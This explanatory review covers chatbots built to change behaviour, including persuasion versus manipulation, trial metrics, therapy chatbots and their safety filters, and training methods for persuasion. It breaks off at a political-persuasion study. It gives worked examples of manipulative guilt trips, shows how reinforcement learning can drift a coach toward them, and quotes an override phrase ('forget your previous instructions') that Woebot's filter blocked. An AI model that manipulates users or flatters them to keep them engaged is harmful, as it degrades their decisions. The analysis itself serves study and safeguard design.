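# Chatbots Built to Change Behaviour: Persuasion, Therapy and the Evidence on Their Effects

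## Terms, and how effects on users are measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in text or speech. Older chatbots follow scripts written by their developers. Many recent ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to almost anything a user types. When people use chatbots to look things up, draft letters or write code, any effect on what they believe or do is a by-product. Other chatbots are built to have such effects. A therapy chatbot delivers techniques from psychotherapy to reduce symptoms of mental illness. Health-coaching chatbots are designed to get people to walk more or stop smoking, and fundraising chatbots ask for donations. A companion chatbot, which its maker offers as a friend, partner or character, may be tuned to keep people talking.

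Research on these systems comes from medicine, psychology, computer science, communication studies and philosophy, which do not share a vocabulary. Even "persuasion" means different things across these fields. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that social psychologists usually measure it as a change of attitude shortly after a message, while communication scholars also count changes in behaviour and changes that last.

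### Persuasion and its neighbours

In the broad sense, persuasion is any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether by good reasons or not. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of it and deception as a special case of manipulation. They set coercion apart, as a different form of influence. Nudging comes from a separate literature on the design of choices. A chatbot that coaches people to walk more could send any of these messages:

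| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Communication meant to change beliefs or behaviour, by good reasons or otherwise | "Go on, take the stairs today." |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence | "Your log shows you slept longer on the days you walked." (It does.) |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the person's capacity to reason | "Your kids will remember which parent couldn't keep up." |
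| Deception | Manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief | "Your log shows you slept longer on the days you walked." (It doesn't.) |
| Coercion | Influence by a threat too heavy to refuse | "Reach 8,000 steps by midnight or you lose your health insurance." |
| Nudging | Changing how a choice is laid out while leaving every option open | "There's a walk in your calendar for 12.30. Tap to remove it." |

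The examples of rational persuasion and deception use the same words. A researcher can distinguish them only by checking the log, so one who classifies messages from transcripts alone will miss some deception. A message can also deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives cases in which a true statement, or silence, causes a false belief. For example, if the user slept longer after two walks and worse after five others, a message that mentions only the first group is accurate but misleading.

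The traditional definition of deception also requires an intention to deceive, which is hard to apply to software. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs. They define a manipulative output as one that is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do, that exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, and that is likely to degrade their decision-making. Researchers can check a message against this definition without deciding whether a language model intends anything.

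Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they define it as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The line about the children is an open guilt trip, so an account that requires covert influence has trouble with it, whereas an account based on pressure does not. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would also count graphic pictures of smokers' lungs. Empirical researchers tend to use a list of cues instead, so their counts of "manipulative messages" depend on what is on the list. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, look for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and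 false urgency.

Nudges are a disputed borderline case. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, define a nudge as a change to the structure of a decision that alters behaviour predictably, forbids nothing, leaves the economic incentives roughly as they were and is "easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in Congiu and Moscati, 2022, *A Review of Nudges*). The calendar entry fits this definition. So does a surgeon's choice to quote a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate, though philosophers still argue about whether the surgeon is manipulating the patient.

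In practice, one conversation can fall into more than one category. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a human fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. A chatbot can do the same, so the categories apply better to individual messages than to whole products.

### Designed, instructed, trained

"Optimised to change behaviour" can describe three quite different things that a developer does.

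A developer can *design* a chatbot around a goal. For the walking coach, this means choosing its exercises, the timing of its reminders, its tone and what happens when the user skips a day. A fully scripted chatbot can be optimised in this sense even if no one has measured whether it works.

A developer can *instruct* a general-purpose model to pursue the goal, usually through a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This doesn't change the model itself. Researchers typically write only a paragraph or so, as Wardle and colleagues note, and the model's learned patterns determine the rest of the conversation. Even so, small differences in wording can change what an experiment tests. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal using two different prompts. One told it to use specific manipulative cues. The other stated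 the goal without the cues and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive. The second prompt is the better guide to how a model behaves when someone simply asks it to persuade, and the first to what it can do when someone asks it to manipulate.

A developer can also *train* the system on measured outcomes. The developer records what people did or believed after different messages, then adjusts the system to send the more successful kinds of message more often. The method may be as simple as a program that learns which reminder to send to each person, or it may involve further training of the language model itself. The choice of outcome matters most. Minutes spent in the app are easier to record than steps walked, but a coaching chatbot trained on minutes may get better at holding users' attention without getting them to walk more.

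One product can combine all three, but evidence about one does not carry over to the others. For example, an experiment on an instructed model does not measure how much training would add. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that chatbots can persuade when nobody designed them to.

### From group means to an effect

Suppose a man walks more after a month with a chatbot coach. To know whether the coach caused the change, researchers would also have to observe him in the same month without it, which is impossible. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* (Hesser, 2020) describes the standard solution. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and researchers can observe only one of them. But if they assign people to groups at random, the groups will on average be alike in age, health, motivation and everything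 else, measured or not. Any later difference between the groups is then due to the assignment or to chance.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 200 adults to the walking coach and 200 to a printed leaflet on walking. Four weeks later, they read the step counts from all the participants' phones and ask the participants how important walking is to them.

| | Chatbot group | Leaflet group | Effect |
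|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps a day | 6,750 | 6,000 | 750 steps |
| Same, standardised (standard deviation 3,000 in each group) | | | 750 ÷ 3,000 = 0.25 SD |
| People averaging 7,500 steps or more | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 percentage points |
| Odds of averaging 7,500 or more | 80 to 120 | 60 to 140 | odds ratio 1.56 |
| Mean importance rating, 0 to 100 | 65 | 60 | 5 points |

The *standardised effect* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. It appears in papers as SD, d, g or SMD. If step counts follow a bell curve, 0.25 SD means that the average person in the chatbot group walks more than about 60% of the leaflet group. Standardising lets readers compare trials that use different scales, such as different depression questionnaires. However, the result depends on who took part. Cochrane, an organisation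 known for systematic reviews of medical research, warns in its handbook that the same real difference gives a different standardised effect where people vary more. If the trial had recruited a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps, the same 750 steps would be 0.15 SD.

A *percentage-point effect* is the difference between two percentages, or between two means on a scale from 0 to 100. A ten-point effect on the step target means that ten more people in every hundred reached it. But a five-point difference in the mean importance rating doesn't show how many people changed, since everyone might have moved by five points, or one person in ten by fifty.

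Another mistake is to read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The chatbot group was a third more likely to reach the target (40% against 30%), but the odds ratio is 1.56, which a hurried reader will take to mean "56% more likely". Cochrane calls this misreading quite common, and it exaggerates the effect most when the outcome is frequent.

Chance affects all of these figures. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval around the 750 steps runs from roughly 160 to 1,340. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. The invented result is therefore good evidence that the coach has some effect, but poor evidence of its size.

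Chatbots complicate measurement in a way that pills do not, because no two participants get the same conversation. The measured effect is an average over the conversations that a particular model, prompt and interface produced. For this reason, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, complain of papers that report only that they "tested ChatGPT".

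### Offering a chatbot and using one

Now suppose that only 120 of the 200 people in the chatbot group ever opened the app. The 750 steps are an average over all 200, including the 80 who never opened it. This is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people receive it. It is useful to an employer or a health service because it measures the effect of making the app available.

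A user wants to know instead how the app affects the people who use it. Suppose the analysis leaves out the 80 people who never opened it, and the other 120 averaged 7,500 steps, 1,500 more than the leaflet group. This comparison is unfair because people who open a walking app were probably keener walkers to begin with, while the leaflet group still includes its share of less keen people. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* (Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues, 2026) describes this "per-protocol" analysis as prone to selection bias for that reason.

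Hesser explains an alternative that keeps the randomisation. The intention-to-treat effect is a weighted average:

effect of the offer = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

If the app has no effect on people who never open it, the last term is zero, and the effect on users is 750 ÷ 0.6 = 1,250 steps. The other 250 steps in the earlier comparison came from the kind of people who used the app. The assumption can fail, because a daily notification might prompt someone to walk more even if they never open the app.

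Most experiments on persuasive conversation avoid the problem by paying people to take part. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, required at least five exchanges with the model. This design estimates the effect of a conversation that takes place. The effect of making a chatbot available also depends on how many people start talking to it, how long they stay and who they are. If a city offered the walking coach to everyone and 5% of residents used it, with the same benefit to each, the average gain across all residents would be about 63 steps a day. Similarly, an average harm close to zero across everyone with access can conceal a large harm to a few heavy users.

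### Compared with what

The 750 steps are the difference between using the coach and getting a leaflet. The difference would probably be larger if the comparison group got nothing, and it might disappear if that group used a rival coaching app.

People in a *waitlist* group get nothing during the trial and receive the treatment afterwards. They go through the same measurements as the treatment group, so the comparison removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as an illness running its course or people who signed up at their worst returning towards normal. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* notes that it does not remove the expectation of benefit, because everyone knows who is waiting. People on the list may also put off changing until their turn comes, a possibility that *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* discusses.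 If they do, any treatment compared with the waitlist will look more effective than it is.

Comparing a chatbot with a *leaflet* removes the effect of the information and leaves the effect of everything else that comes with a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues used a version of the leaflet, a set of cards that participants flipped over on screen. Both the cards and the model presented only one side of the issue, so the comparison shows how much more effect a slanted conversation has than slanted reading material, but not the total effect of either.

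*Neutral chat* is a stricter control, since both groups talk to a chatbot and only the subject differs. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* argues for this kind of control when studying the effect of personal, emotionally meaningful conversation, because a waitlist cannot separate that effect from the effect of using a chatbot at all. *Another chatbot* built for the same purpose is stricter still. However, if the two chatbots do equally well, the trial cannot show whether both worked or neither did, unless it also included a group that received nothing.

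Birk and colleagues list what a good comparison should hold constant: structure, attention, credibility, expectancy and the sense of getting a plausible treatment. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, warn that a dull control inflates the chatbot's apparent benefit and that a control with active ingredients can hide a real benefit.

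### What counts as a change

In the invented trial, the importance rating measured an *attitude*. The researchers could also have asked whether people planned to walk tomorrow, which is an *intention*, or how often they walked last week, which is *self-reported behaviour*. The phones recorded *observed behaviour*. A chatbot may change one of these outcomes without changing another. People can come to think walking is important without walking more. They can also misremember how often they walked, or give the answer they think the researchers want, which is a particular risk when the question comes right after ten minutes with an enthusiastic coach. Good trials keep these outcomes separate. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, for example, lists the intention to practise self-care and the actual uptake of it as two measures.

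Some measures of behaviour are more demanding than others. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100, then to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and then to donate part of their bonus payment. The charity was fictitious and the donation was not real, but participants believed they were giving up money, which makes it a harder test than a rating. However, the sum was small, and participants made the decision within a study, minutes after the conversation.

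Some outcomes can't be observed from outside. Depression trials rely largely on what patients report, often through the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores symptoms from 0 to 27, or its counterpart for anxiety, the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21. Self-report is the accepted measure for these outcomes, but it makes the choice of comparison group more important, because the patients rating their own symptoms may know they got the chatbot and expect it to help.

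## Applications designed to change what users do

A company may optimise for a different outcome from the one researchers measure in a trial. A chatbot that coaches people to walk more might raise step counts in a study while its maker adjusts it every week to sell more subscriptions. It helps to sort these applications by who chose the goal, which behaviour they target, what the operator can measure, and whether the user asked for the change.

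| Application | Who sets the goal | Target behaviour | Obvious measure of success | Did the user ask for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Developer, often with clinicians | Practising techniques from therapy | Symptom scores | Usually |
| Health coach | Developer or health service, often with the user | Exercise, diet, not smoking | Steps, meals, cigarettes | Usually |
| Political canvassing agent | Campaign | Voting, or voting a certain way | Stated support, turnout | No |
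| Fundraising agent | Charity or campaign | Giving | Donations | No |
| Shopping assistant | Retailer | Buying | Sales | Asked for help with choosing |
| Advertising inside a chatbot | Advertiser | Clicking, buying | Clicks, sales | No |
| Debt-collection agent | Creditor or collection firm | Repaying | Payments, promises to pay | No |
| Companion app tuned for retention | App company | Returning, staying, subscribing | Active days, minutes, renewals | Asked for company |
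| General assistant | Nobody, officially | None declared | Users' approval of replies | Depends on the conversation |

The measures in the fourth column follow from each goal. An operator may optimise something else, and outsiders often can't tell.

Most therapy chatbots and health coaches pursue a goal that the user shares, since a person who downloads a stop-smoking app presumably wants to stop. The goals match less closely when an institution chooses the product. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a review of apps that young people use, describes Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot that American school districts buy for pupils in grades 4 to 12. Its maker cites reduced absences as one of the benefits, a goal that matters to schools but that few pupils would ask for.

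Canvassing, fundraising and debt-collection agents typically approach people who had not planned to vote, give or pay that day. Of these people, only debtors have an existing obligation. Success is also easy to record in these trades because a payment either arrives or doesn't, whereas measuring a therapy chatbot's success depends on what users report about their own moods.

Shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, sometimes serve both the shopper and the retailer. If someone asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner, a good recommendation helps them and can earn the retailer a sale. But their interests conflict when the quietest model is cheap, or when the shopper's old machine only needs a new filter.

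Advertising inside a chatbot can take two forms. In one, the company sells labelled space next to the answer. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements of this kind in ChatGPT, and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. In the other, the sponsor's message is part of the answer, for instance because the system prompt includes an instruction to favour a certain brand. Users will find it much harder to discount a recommendation in the middle of a conversation about something else than to ignore a labelled box, especially if they don't know that anyone paid for the recommendation.

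People use companion apps such as Replika for conversation, and the company earns money if they keep coming back. A developer can raise retention, the share of users still active after a given time, by sending notifications, ending every reply with a question, or training the model to prolong conversations. A companion platform can also host something that looks like therapy. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, mention a Character.ai character called "Licensed CBT Therapist", which has reportedly had nearly 20 million chats.

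### From ELIZA to generative therapy

The idea of a software therapist is about as old as the chatbot. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT created ELIZA, a program that matched patterns in what a user typed and replied like a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects a client's statements back. Rosenberg recalls in *Building the Foundation Model for Mental Health* that users confided in ELIZA even though they knew it was a program. Rosenberg's firm invests in a therapy chatbot, so the anecdote is also a sales argument, but Weizenbaum himself found the users' attachment troubling.

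Half a century later the psychologist Alison Darcy and colleagues at Stanford tried several ways of making mental health care more engaging, including games and immersive video. According to a TED interview with Darcy, the most effective option looked a lot like ELIZA. It became Woebot, which started on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Harvard's *Woebot* reports that in 2023 the chatbot sent only messages that conversation designers and mental health experts had approved in advance, and used AI only to interpret what users wrote.

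Meanwhile, language models that could write their own replies had arrived. Woebot's company tested a generative version in 2023 but seems never to have sold one. It retired the app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had reported in advance. In explaining the shutdown, Aguilar, who interviewed Darcy, emphasises cost and the tension between regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and business needs (*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Golden and Aboujaoude also cite a general preference for generative systems.

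The month after Woebot closed, the start-up Slingshot AI released Ash, a generative chatbot that it advertised as the first AI designed for therapy. Headspace, the meditation company, offers a generative chatbot called Ebb. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson had been working on Therabot at Dartmouth College since 2019. It is still not for sale, and Heinz told Valley News (2026) that he couldn't say when or whether it would be.

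Others have left the market. The founder of Yara, a comparable app, shut it down and expressed doubts to Fortune (2025) about the approach of taking models "trained on all the slop of the internet" and then training them to behave. The company had also run out of money.

| Product | How it produces replies | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Script | Retired June 2025 | HLTH |
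| Wysa | Script with generative parts | Available, May 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| Therabot | Generative | Research studies only, August 2026 | Valley News |
| Ash | Generative | Among current products, October 2026 | Golden and Aboujaoude |
| Ebb | Generative | Among current products, October 2026 | Golden and Aboujaoude |
| Youper | Script with generative parts | Gone from both main app stores, April 2026 | Common Sense Media |
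| Earkick | Generative | Gone from Apple's App Store, April 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| Yara | Generative | Shut down, 2025 | Fortune |

The chatbot Ash left the UK in January 2026 over medical device rules, according to an online company profile, *Slingshot AI*. Youper and Earkick, which together claimed more than three million users, disappeared without notifying them.

### How a therapy chatbot works

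A scripted chatbot is a decision tree. The user taps a button or types a sentence, and the program assigns the input to one of its prewritten branches and sends the next stored message. Clinicians can read every message the program could send, but people describe their troubles in ways its writers did not foresee.

Many health chatbots use a more flexible version of this. If someone writes to a walking coach "did 20 minutes round the park", the software classifies the message as a report of a walk, extracts the number, looks up the weekly goal in a database and fills in a prewritten reply. A generative chatbot instead composes each reply from the conversation, its instructions and its training.

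In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared scripted and generative versions of Woebot in a two-week trial with 160 adults. In one exchange they print from the generative version, the user wrote that the day had been stressful and then, when asked about feelings, "I'm depressed." The program replied that the stress seemed to have left the user feeling down, and asked whether that was right. The user answered, "Pretty much." Based on such confirmations, the researchers found that the generative version captured the user's problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version.

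For users in a low mood, the next step was an exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which is based on the idea that people's thinking influences how they feel and act. In an invented example, the program asks what went through the user's mind at the worst moment of the day. The user types, "Everyone at work thinks I'm useless." The program describes some common distortions, or habits of inaccurate thinking, and asks whether any of them fits. The user picks mind-reading, or assuming you know what others think. The program asks for the evidence, and the user remembers that one colleague criticised one slide and that two others wanted a copy of the presentation. The program then asks for a version of the thought that fits these facts, and the user writes, "Tom didn't like one slide, and I can fix it."

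The user does most of the reasoning in this exercise. A chatbot that simply assured users that their colleagues respect them would be pleasant to talk to, but it would skip the exercise. Campellone et al. make a similar point about general-purpose models, which tend to give answers where a therapist would guide the client to find one.

A script can deliver this exercise with stored questions and a menu of distortions. A generative model can ask about the slide, but it can also write something harmful, so developers put checks around it. In the generative Woebot, each message went through these steps:

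1. A classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. If it found one, the message never reached the language model, and the user was offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier checked that the message was on topic. Gibberish, or an attempt such as "forget your previous instructions", led back to the exercise.
3. The system sent the message to the language model together with a short set of rules, drawn up with clinicians' guidance. The model was not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
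4. A filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, screened both the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm content.
5. The program checked the format of the reply and searched it for banned words before showing it to the user.

After the trial, company staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. They did find that when one user wrote only that they felt "hungover", the program answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which no rule forbade. The result shows that the filters worked as specified with a model from 2022, on adults without recent suicide attempts, but it depends on the company's assessment of its own product.

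Such checks do not change the model itself. In an interview with Crisis Now, Jacobson contrasts them with Therabot's method, fine-tuning on examples from experts, which changes how the model responds before anyone writes a prompt. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researchers developed their own training set from current best practice in psychotherapy. A user who reports feeling nervous and overwhelmed might get the reply "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." Heinz told Valley News that the team trained its model "from scratch", which is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning, since fine-tuning starts from an existing model. The phrase may be more accurate for the training examples, which the team developed itself, than for the model.

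Wysa, whose maker claims six million users in 105 countries, is more cautious. An executive said in a MobiHealthNews *Q&A* that its AI was "in a sense, put in a box", where it interpreted what users meant. The company has since added generative components, but its *Responsible (Generative) AI for Mental Health* rules them out for high-risk conversations and requires clinicians to approve the decision framework behind them.

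### When a person steps in

When Therabot or Wysa detects a risk, the user still has to make the call for help. Therabot shows a button for emergency services or a crisis line. Wysa has a permanent SOS button and also prompts users towards help when its software detects distress. According to the company, 5.2% of users trigger the SOS feature in a year, and its software detects 82% of these incidents.

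*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 125 adults by Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care through employers. The researchers set the classifier to be highly sensitive, and a clinician read every flagged conversation within two hours. Ten participants set off an alert over two weeks, and none of them needed a phone call. One, for example, was thinking about a loved one's death, and another had described feeling like a burden. At the same rate, a service with a million users would send clinicians 80,000 alerts every two weeks, so there is strong pressure to make the classifier less sensitive or drop the human review.

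Schools already have staff who can respond when a pupil is in crisis. When Common Sense Media's testers posed as pupils in crisis on Alongside and on Sonar, another school product, a person phoned the guardian and informed the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. But in at least one other test, Alongside's software rated a mention of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor looking at the dashboard might have overlooked it.

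Sonar goes furthest in human oversight. Its AI suggests replies and flags concerns, but a trained human coach sends every message. This is labour-intensive, with each coach having about 15 conversations open on average and 30 or more at busy times. Common Sense Media warns that coaches under such conditions may come to approve the AI's suggestions without much thought.

### Behaviour change techniques in health coaches

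The best inventory of what health chatbots contain is *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, by Fu, Burns and colleagues (2026). They searched nine databases for studies published before March 2024 and found 43 on text chatbots that used some form of AI. Physical activity was the most common target, with 18 studies, followed by stress management with 16 and diet with 11. Only one study dealt with alcohol. In 27 studies the chatbot was a routine coach that held scheduled sessions, in 12 it was an assistant that people contacted when they wanted, and in four it combined both roles.

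Of the 43 studies, 28 named a theory behind the design. CBT was the most common, with 13. Six used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the client works through mixed feelings about a change and finds their own reasons for it. Four used COM-B, a framework in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. A coach built on motivational interviewing would ask a reluctant walker what they'd gain from walking more. A designer using COM-B would first try to find out whether the obstacle is a bad knee, an unsafe street or a lack of interest.

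Theories are broad, so Fu and colleagues also coded the chatbots against a standard list of 93 behaviour change techniques in 16 groups. These groups were the most common:

| Group of techniques | Studies (of 43) | What a walking coach might send |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and monitoring | 31 | "You walked on four days this week, up from two." |
| Shaping knowledge | 27 | "Start with ten minutes at a pace where you can still talk." |
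| Social support | 26 | "Rainy weeks are hard. Well done for getting out at all." |
| Goals and planning | 24 | "Which three days suit you next week?" |
| Associations | 13 | "It's 12.30, time for your walk." |
| Repetition and substitution | 11 | "Same route after lunch again today?" |
| Reward and threat | 9 | "Five walks done. You've earned a badge." |

No study used antecedents, a group of techniques that includes changing a person's surroundings (for example, putting walking shoes by the door), or scheduled consequences, in which rewards follow a set plan. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the resources these techniques require and to chatbots' limited control over the user's environment.

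These counts record which techniques a chatbot used, not how well it used them. A single technique was enough for a study to count towards a group, so a chatbot that once asked for a goal scores the same as one that reviews goals every week. The list also mostly covers the period before generative products. More than half of the studies used ready-made platforms such as Google Dialogflow, which sort messages into categories much as the walking coach above does, and another 12 used finished apps such as Woebot and Wysa. Developers can write the same techniques into a generative model's instructions, but they cannot know in advance exactly how the model will word them or whether it will use them.

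### What companies disclose about optimisation

Slingshot AI has published more than most companies about how it trains its product. Its *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* describes three phases. The model first learns from a large body of behavioural health data. The company's clinicians then fine-tune it to teach it, for instance, when to challenge a user and when to end a conversation. Tech Brew (2025) adds that the clinicians write example replies for the fine-tuning and that the therapy data amount to about 1% of the underlying model's training data.

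In the third phase, reinforcement learning adapts Ash to immediate and longer-term "signals from the conversation". The announcement doesn't specify these signals, which could be signs that a user feels better, thumbs-up ratings, or whether the user returns the next day. Each would train the chatbot to behave differently. The company also describes Ash differently to different audiences. It calls Ash the "first AI designed for therapy", but in slides on the FDA's website it describes a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress.

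Heinz says that Therabot is optimised for wellbeing, never for engagement for its own sake, and that the team has never trained on participants' conversations. If so, the team probably optimises it through design choices and expert examples rather than by learning from which conversations left people better off. This avoids the temptation to reward the wrong signal, but it also removes one way of finding out which replies help.

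Researchers also measure engagement more often than results. In the review by Fu and colleagues, 37 of the 43 studies measured engagement and 33 measured any change in health behaviour. The Woebot trial shows that engagement can be a misleading measure. Users exchanged more messages with the scripted version than with the generative one, 342 on average against 267, even though the generative version understood them better, so a company that optimised for message count would have kept the scripted version.

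### General assistants as a borderline case

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no stated goal of changing users' behaviour, yet many people use them as coaches or counsellors. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had used AI chatbots for mental health advice. In an online sample of 499 adults who said they had a mental health condition, 48.7% had used tools like ChatGPT for help with it. Only 4% of respondents to a New Hampshire survey reported by Valley News used AI for therapy or companionship. These surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate.

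Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, suggest judging whether a system is a coach by what happens in the conversation. They count it as one when it goes beyond factual answers and helps someone clarify a goal, reflect, plan or stay motivated. The same assistant can therefore answer factual questions at one time and coach at another, without any change to the product.

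Such assistants are also optimised, partly using people's judgements of which replies are better, and a reply that people like does not always do them good. Heinz told Valley News that these models can be "overly agreeable" at their foundation, and that they need guardrails "both in training and deployment". Someone who asks a general assistant for a walking plan has chosen the goal themselves, unlike a debtor or donor whom a chatbot is built to persuade. But if they later write that they'd rather stay in, the reply they'd like most may be one that encourages them to skip the walk.

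## Training chatbots to persuade: methods and experiments

A developer who wants the walking coach to get more people walking can use several methods. Writing a new prompt takes minutes, while reinforcement learning requires thousands of scored conversations and changes the model itself.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

The easiest method is to name a strategy in the system prompt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, wrote eight prompts of this kind. They told the model to tell stories in one prompt, to appeal to the listener's own moral values in another, and to offer plenty of facts and evidence in a third. In the most basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

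In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects conversations that went well and trains the model to reproduce the chatbot's side of them. For the walking coach, these might be the thousand chats after which people walked furthest. Some of those people would have gone for a walk anyway, and the model imitates everything the chatbot did in the chats, including habits that had nothing to do with the result.

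A reward model is a second model, trained on conversations with both good and bad outcomes to predict how well a reply will do. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts several replies at each turn, say 12, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The chatbot doesn't change, so the method works even on a commercial model that the developer can't modify. But drafting 12 replies takes 12 times as much computation as drafting one, and the reward model can only choose from replies the chatbot could already write.

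Reinforcement learning feeds the scores back into the chatbot. The model writes replies, a reward model or a user scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A common form of the objective, which *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses for example, is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

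- x is the conversation so far and y is the model's reply.
- r(x, y) is the reward, for instance 1 if the user went for a walk and 0 if not.
- π is the model in training, which gives every possible reply a probability, and π₀ is the original model.
- E is the average over many conversations, with replies written by π.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π ÷ π₀) over the replies that π writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
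- β sets the price of drifting.

Suppose the original coach answers a reluctant walker with an honest reason nine times in ten and with a guilt trip once in ten. The honest reason earns an average reward of 0.5 and the guilt trip 0.7. If β is 1, the model that maximises the objective sends guilt trips 12% of the time. If β is 0.1, it sends them 45% of the time. If β is 0.01, as in several of the experiments below or cited here, it sends almost only guilt trips. The penalty keeps the model close to the original coach's behaviour, but it applies equally to good and bad changes.

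Long conversations are harder to train on because a single result at the end doesn't show which turn produced it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, probe a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn and reward the persuader for the change.

### A bandit with two messages

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses from a short list of messages and records which one worked in which situation. It does not need a language model. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the algorithm resembles a gambler trying to find the best machine while still playing.

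Suppose the walking coach has two reminders. One describes a benefit ("Twenty minutes now and you'll sleep better") and the other makes a comparison ("Most of your group have already been out"). The program notes the weather and whether the user walks within the hour. After 40 days, the record looks like this:

| Weather | Message | Sent | Walked | Estimated success | Chance of being chosen next |
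|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Benefit | 10 | 6 | 58% | 80% |
| Dry | Comparison | 10 | 4 | 42% | 20% |
| Wet | Benefit | 10 | 2 | 25% | 9% |
| Wet | Comparison | 10 | 5 | 50% | 91% |

The estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each message, so that a message with no history starts at 50%. On a dry day, the program uses a method called Thompson sampling: it draws a random success rate for each message from the range that the record makes plausible, and sends the message with the higher draw. With these records, the benefit message, which has the higher estimate, wins about 80% of the draws. The program still sends the comparison sometimes because ten tries are few, and if it stopped, it could never detect a mistake in the estimates.

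If the program sends this message today and the user stays in, the message's record falls to 6 out of 11, and its chance of being chosen on the next dry day falls from 80% to 74%. As the records grow, the plausible ranges narrow and the program sends the weaker message less and less often.

In a 30-day exercise study, *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a bandit chose one of four types of message and a language model wrote the message. The published formula for the expected reward adds a term for the person's situation to a term for the type of message. The situation term is the same for all four types, so it cannot affect which type has the highest expected reward. To send different messages in dry and wet weather, a bandit needs either separate records for each, as in the table, or a term for each combination of weather and message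 type.

### The levers of political persuasion

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, is by far the largest test of prompting, fine-tuning and reward models on real people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, tens of thousands of UK adults from the survey platform Prolific discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some had more than one conversation, and the data include over 91,000 conversations in which the model tried to persuade. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing.

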